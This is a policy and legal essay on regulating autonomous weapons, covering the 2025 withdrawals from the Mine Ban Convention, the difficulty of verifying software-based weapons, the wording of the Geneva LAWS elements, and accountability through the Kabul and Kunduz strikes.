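Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Convention, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so the last was complete in February 2026. The treaty had 166 parties before they left. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the five withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations under the treaty until its war with Russia ends. Human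 Rights Watch says the treaty does not allow this.

All five departing states border Russia and cited the threat from it as their reason for leaving. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) adds that Finland and Lithuania were preparing to make their own anti-personnel mines. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, the Finnish army planned to start training conscripts with them in 2026.

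A narrower definition would probably not have kept these states in the treaty. Finland had used the exclusion for operator-triggered munitions and still wanted the banned kind, probably because its army has to defend a long border with few soldiers and the banned kind works without anyone watching it. Autonomous weapons are attractive largely for the same reason. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* article argues that the exits show that a weapon's usefulness "can overrule the desirability of humanitarian limitations".

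Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that complete bans have had better compliance in war than rules permitting some uses, and gave the bans on mines and cluster munitions as examples. The five withdrawals weaken that claim but don't refute it, because the states left openly instead of cheating and most parties stayed. Lamberth and Scharre's other finding, that armies mostly restrain themselves because they expect an enemy to retaliate in kind, explains the withdrawals better. They cite a study of 48 wars that concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". The withdrawing states had promised not to use a weapon that their most likely enemy was using against Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position. A narrow ban would reduce the pressure to withdraw if it left them the weapons they most wanted for their defence.

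### Lessons for software

Some of the old wording would work well for software. Protocol IV's phrase "one of their combat functions" suits a drone with several modes. Under similar wording, an army could not exempt a drone from a treaty by saying that its crews normally approve each target. The Canadian word "altered" suits software updates, since a drone that becomes autonomous through a download would count from that moment, whatever its original design. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people already borrows from the mine treaty, where those words have worked for nearly three decades.

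The chemical convention's method, a broad definition with exceptions for certain purposes, is also a possible model. Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend a related approach in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which drafters start with a broad, neutral base definition and add terms for the particular systems they want to discuss. They want the base to cover existing weapons so that governments can't avoid the subject by choosing a definition that no existing weapon meets. They also criticise the Geneva text as too broad, because a system that shoots down missiles can cause "loss of life" when debris falls on a town.

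However, the chemical method depends on checking types and quantities, and software has no good equivalent of this check. A hundred tonnes of nerve agent is suspicious whatever its owner says, but a targeting program is the same file whether an army keeps one copy for research or has installed it in 10,000 drones.

Drones can also change category faster than explosive charges can. A soldier who wants to turn command-detonated charges into mines has to rig them one at a time, and leaves tripwires that an enemy or an investigator can find. An army could update the software on a whole fleet of drones in an evening and reverse the change before an inspection. Destroying software is also less convincing than destroying 1.49 million munitions, because an army can delete a program in front of witnesses and keep a copy.

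The mine and cluster treaties have worked without routine inspections. Members report publicly on their stocks, and outside researchers identify the weapons from fragments and unexploded remains. Outside researchers would catch fewer violations of a treaty on AI weapons, because a drone's wreck is much weaker evidence of an autonomous attack, as in the Kargu-2 case, than a submunition in a field is of a cluster attack.

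The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention may be the closest precedent for AI arms control, since it defines what it bans by purpose, covers things that are easy to copy and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the difficulty of verifying that treaty with that of verifying rules on AI, and warns that arms control without credible verification may do little for security.

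Lamberth and Scharre suggest three substitutes for counting weapons: intrusive inspections, limits on features that outsiders can see, such as size and payload, and restrictions on computing hardware. Limits on visible features most resemble older treaties. States could cap the warhead size of any drone that can hunt for targets, although they would still have to agree on which drones those are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, so controls on large data centres would miss much of the problem.

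Engineers might instead build the limit into the weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers fitting military systems with secure chips that could prove to other states which rules the system follows. An army could still stop cooperating at any time, or replace the chip when a war began. The arrangement could hold if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. The mine treaty did not meet this condition on Russia's border.

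## What states can be held to account for on each side of the line

If an army bombs the wrong house, mostly the same law applies whether a pilot, a program or a drone chose the target. A treaty on autonomous weapons would add duties for some systems.

### The law that applies to any tool

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. Lawyers judge them by the information reasonably available at the time, so a commander who checks three good sources and still hits the wrong house may have broken no rule. But a commander who checks nothing has failed to verify the target, even if it turns out to be military.

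If soldiers break a rule, their state is responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts" of the members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. The general law of state responsibility also makes the state responsible when soldiers exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that the government meant any harm, unless the rule that the soldiers broke requires intent. A government can't escape responsibility by blaming a drone's software, because the people who launch the drone are members of its armed forces.

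Individual criminal responsibility is much harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who honestly believed the target was military normally lacks that intent. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for a similar crime, so the outcome may depend on the court. Under command responsibility, a commander is also liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. This covers a commander who knows that his officers launch drones into crowded markets and lets them continue, but not a mistake made by the drone itself, because a machine can't commit a crime.

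Human rights law protects life and liberty in war as well as in peace, although international humanitarian law largely determines whether a killing in battle is arbitrary. The most useful human rights rule here is the duty to investigate deaths. The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to do this promptly and independently, and to let the family take part. How far this duty extends to strikes abroad is disputed.

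### "Must" and "should" in the Geneva elements

Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report determines which systems the other elements cover. None of the elements is binding, so a "must" in the report can only refer to a duty a state already has from another source.

Delegations still argued about these words because a later treaty could copy them. On 3 September, according to the UN's machine-generated transcript, the Chair deleted a paragraph about manufacturing and transferring unlawful systems. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked "watering down existing obligations".

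The table shows what happened to each subject in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft by the time the final report was adopted. The information on deletions comes mainly from *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 that compares the final report with a June draft.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By adoption in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
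| Systems that nobody can use lawfully | Use is "prohibited" | Restrictions on them remain |
| Uses whose effects people can't anticipate and limit | "Prohibited" | Deleted |
| Making, acquiring or transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Human judgement and control | "Needed"; states "should" take listed measures to ensure it | Remains as "control and human judgement", without the limit on the number of engagements |
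| Predictability | States "should" ensure that users can adequately anticipate effects | The June draft asked for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability; none of the four words remains |
| Testing and training | "Should" | Measures to reduce risk remain, and people must be able to understand a system's expected effects |
| Legal review of new systems | "Should" | "Must", but only as each state's own obligations require |
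| Review of later modifications | "Should" | Deleted |
| Investigating incidents | States "must" have effective internal mechanisms | Measures on responsibility remain, but the Chair shortened one closing paragraph to avoid "interfering in internal matters" |

The December draft mostly used "must" for duties that states already had, such as preventing and punishing breaches of IHL. It used "should" for newer measures, such as realistic testing and a switch-off mechanism. The draft also used "should" for legal review, which was an anomaly. Stop Killer Robots objected that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal duty, and by 4 September the paragraph on reviews used "must".

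This improved the text less than it might seem. Türkiye read each "must" as a restatement of existing duties and told the United Nations meeting that agreeing to these paragraphs did not mean accepting them as settled customary law, which binds even states that haven't joined the relevant treaty. A lawyer who cited the report to show that Türkiye must review its drones would have to address that statement.

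The argument about predictability lasted two days. According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that engineers already use them, and defined traceability, for example, as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for that.

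Türkiye's point is fair, but it doesn't apply to traceability, because engineers can record what a drone's camera saw and which profile it matched without being able to explain why the model matched them. Mexico told the United Nations meeting that these properties were foundations for accountability, and a case from 1988 shows why. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that year, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. Without the data kept by the ship's Aegis system, investigators could not have established that it was climbing.

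Delegations also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In 2025, Pakistan had distinguished judgement, which meant deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, from control, which meant being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping an attack. Pakistan and Portugal feared that the new wording could include control by a machine. Greece preferred the old wording but told the United Nations meeting that it could accept the new one because it was clear from the text that humans exercise the control.

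The clause on reviewing targets probably mattered more than the word order. The United States and Russia forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. It would have been the closest thing in the elements to a duty to verify each target at the moment of attack.

### One mistake in three versions

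Suppose a European army is fighting abroad against a militia that carries rockets in white pickup trucks. The army's government has joined Additional Protocol I, the International Criminal Court and the European Convention on Human Rights. A plumber in the area drives a white pickup loaded with pipes.

1. An officer launches a drone whose target profile is a pickup carrying rockets, and lets it search a district for two hours. It finds the plumber's truck, attacks it and kills him.
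2. A program flags the truck in surveillance video. An officer approves the target after 20 seconds, and a pilot bombs it.
3. Phone-location data and camera footage link the truck to a militia depot. Soldiers arrest the plumber at a checkpoint and hold him for six weeks.

| | Drone picks the target | Officer approves a recommendation | Soldiers detain him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties probably broken | Precautions and distinction, if the officer could have foreseen such an error | Verification | The ban on arbitrary detention, if the grounds were weak or nobody reviewed them |
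| Who must investigate | The chain of command, and prosecutors if they suspect a war crime | The same | The body that reviews detentions, and prosecutors if guards mistreated him |
| Likely records | Launch order, target profile, test results, and the drone's log if it sent one | The recommendation, the time of approval and the pilot's video | Arrest report, custody register and a possibly secret intelligence file |
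| Where a claim could go | National courts and perhaps the European Court, with poor prospects; his own government could also claim | The same | National courts and then the European Court, with better prospects |

Only the first version involves a system that fits the Geneva characterization. In that version, nobody in the army formed a belief about the plumber's truck, so investigators would have to ask whether launching the drone was reasonable, which depends on what the officer knew about its errors. Suppose tests had shown that the software mistakes one civilian pickup in 500 for a rocket carrier, and suppose 300 civilian pickups would pass through the district during the search. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one pickup is mistaken for a rocket carrier is 1 − (499/500)^300, or about 45%. An officer who had those figures could hardly say that the mistake was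 unforeseeable.

If nobody had tested the drone on trucks like the plumber's, the officer could more plausibly say she didn't know. Her superiors might still have broken the law by giving her an untested weapon, but investigators would struggle to show how likely the error had been. Hankyoreh 21 gives an example of how such a mistake could happen, in which a system learns to recognise armed fighters as people holding something long and thin, and then attacks civilians carrying umbrellas or crutches.

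The elements on testing, legal review and limits on area and duration would help investigators as well as prevent errors. But most of them are only recommendations, and the paragraph that would have required a drone's behaviour to be traceable has been removed. A drone that dives into its target destroys its own computer, so the only images left may be those it transmitted before impact.

In the second version, the characterization doesn't cover the army, so the elements don't apply. The case against the army is probably stronger anyway, because a time-stamped approval after 20 seconds is good evidence that the officer verified nothing. The army has this record only because the software's designers chose to keep it. If the officer had approved the target by phone, investigators might have only his memory to rely on. A criminal charge against him would probably still fail, because he believed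 the truck was carrying rockets.

The plumber's family would struggle to win damages in either case. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German law on official liability did not apply to the country's forces fighting abroad. Suing the manufacturer can be just as hard in some countries. After the *Vincennes* disaster, families sued the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system, but an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iran also took a case to the International Court of Justice, which the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Iran could bring the case only because both states had joined a treaty giving the court jurisdiction, and the families needed a government willing to bring it.

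The detained plumber has a much better chance of compensation, although no weapons rule applies to him, because he is alive to complain and the army has to keep a record of whom it holds. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles detainees to be told why they are being held, to challenge their detention in court and to receive compensation if it was unlawful. The European Court has also been readier to apply the European Convention abroad when soldiers have someone in custody. In 2011 it found that Britain had violated the rights of a man whom its forces had held in Basra for more than three years.

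His main difficulty would be secrecy. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, was in that position after Macedonian officers seized him at the end of 2003 and handed him to the CIA. Officials had apparently confused him with a terrorism suspect of a similar name. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it would have risked exposing state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000 in 2012, nearly nine years after the arrest.

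### The accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, because its programmers couldn't have predicted what it would do, its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless. Stop Killer Robots (2026) similarly said in Geneva that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over weapons.

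In 2013 Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, argued in reply to claims like this that people still decide how to program such a weapon and when to use it. If a commander launches one where she knows it can't tell soldiers from civilians, she is responsible for the result, as she would be if she fired an inaccurate rocket.

Schmitt is right about clear cases and about states, whose responsibility generally doesn't require a guilty mind. In less clear cases, there is a real gap in criminal law. Several people may each have made a small, defensible decision, such as accepting old test images or widening the search area by a kilometre. None intended to kill a civilian, and perhaps none was reckless. But criminal law also deals badly with honest mistakes by human crews, so autonomy widens an existing gap. A strict reporting duty would probably do more to narrow it than a new crime, since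 investigators first need to know who decided what.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, which thinks existing law is enough, told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. If existing law already covers every attack, the definition matters little, because the plumber's family has a legal complaint whether or not the weapon falls inside it.

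Austria replied at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The September negotiations support Austria, because states disagreed about what existing law requires. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel and the United States both wanted to remove or change the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The United States called it redundant, because another clause already required lawful use. Israel said that IHL requires only reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, and that foreseeing the weapon's own effects isn't a condition of lawful use. If the United States is right, the deletion changed nothing in law, but if Israel is right, existing law lacks a duty that Austria thought it plainly contained. The ICRC had also described the clause as putting existing law into practice.

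The argument also has a practical weakness. A general duty to verify targets doesn't require an army to keep the video, test the software on local vehicles or inform the family. Without requirements like these, a breach may never be discovered. Those who favour special rules think that holding anyone to account depends on them.

### Kabul and Kunduz

Two well-documented strikes, both with human crews and human decision-makers, test these arguments.

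On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine of his relatives, including seven children. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike" three days later. On 10 September, the New York Times published an investigation that used security-camera footage from the aid group's office. The footage showed Ahmadi loading water containers, which the military had apparently taken for explosives. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week later.

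An Air Force general then reviewed the case and found no breach of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the military's video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon did not punish anyone.

Existing law covered every part of this strike, as Russia's argument would predict, but the public learned the truth because a charity happened to have a camera. The case is also a reason not to expect too much from records. The military had hours of its own video and still concluded that nobody had broken the law. An officer of the same armed forces reached that conclusion, and the legal test is only whether the crew's belief was reasonable. Better records would have given an independent investigator more to work with, but the American system didn't require an independent investigation.

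The airstrike at Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, received more legal scrutiny. In September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The bombs killed around a hundred people, including many civilians who had come to collect fuel. German prosecutors investigated Klein and closed the case in 2010 because he had believed only insurgents were there. They could check his account against radio recordings and the aircraft's infrared video.

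Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. Germany had paid affected families $5,000 each without accepting liability, and the German courts refused them damages.

In Kunduz, recordings and a duty to investigate led to a credible account of what happened, but not to a conviction or damages. Such an account is a real benefit, and the family of someone killed by an autonomous drone might not get one. An infrared video and a radio recording showed what Klein could have known. For a drone that selected its own target, the equivalent evidence would be its sensor log, its test results and the settings the officer chose, and no binding rule requires an army to keep them.

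None of the Geneva elements would have applied in Kabul or Kunduz, because people chose the targets. If states made the elements on investigation binding, armies would have a reason to classify strikes as ones where a person chose the target. As with the Patriot and the Kargu-2, it would be hard to disprove an officer's claim that she had picked the target herself. Investigators would have to establish who chose the target before they knew whether the duty to investigate applied.

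Governments could avoid this problem by requiring their armies to record, for every attack, what first identified the target, who confirmed it, from which sources, and how long that took. This would add little work for strikes that already pass through a computer, and armies could keep the records secret from everyone except investigators. The records would show whether a system had acted autonomously and would be just as useful in the case of the officer who spent 20 seconds on the plumber's truck.
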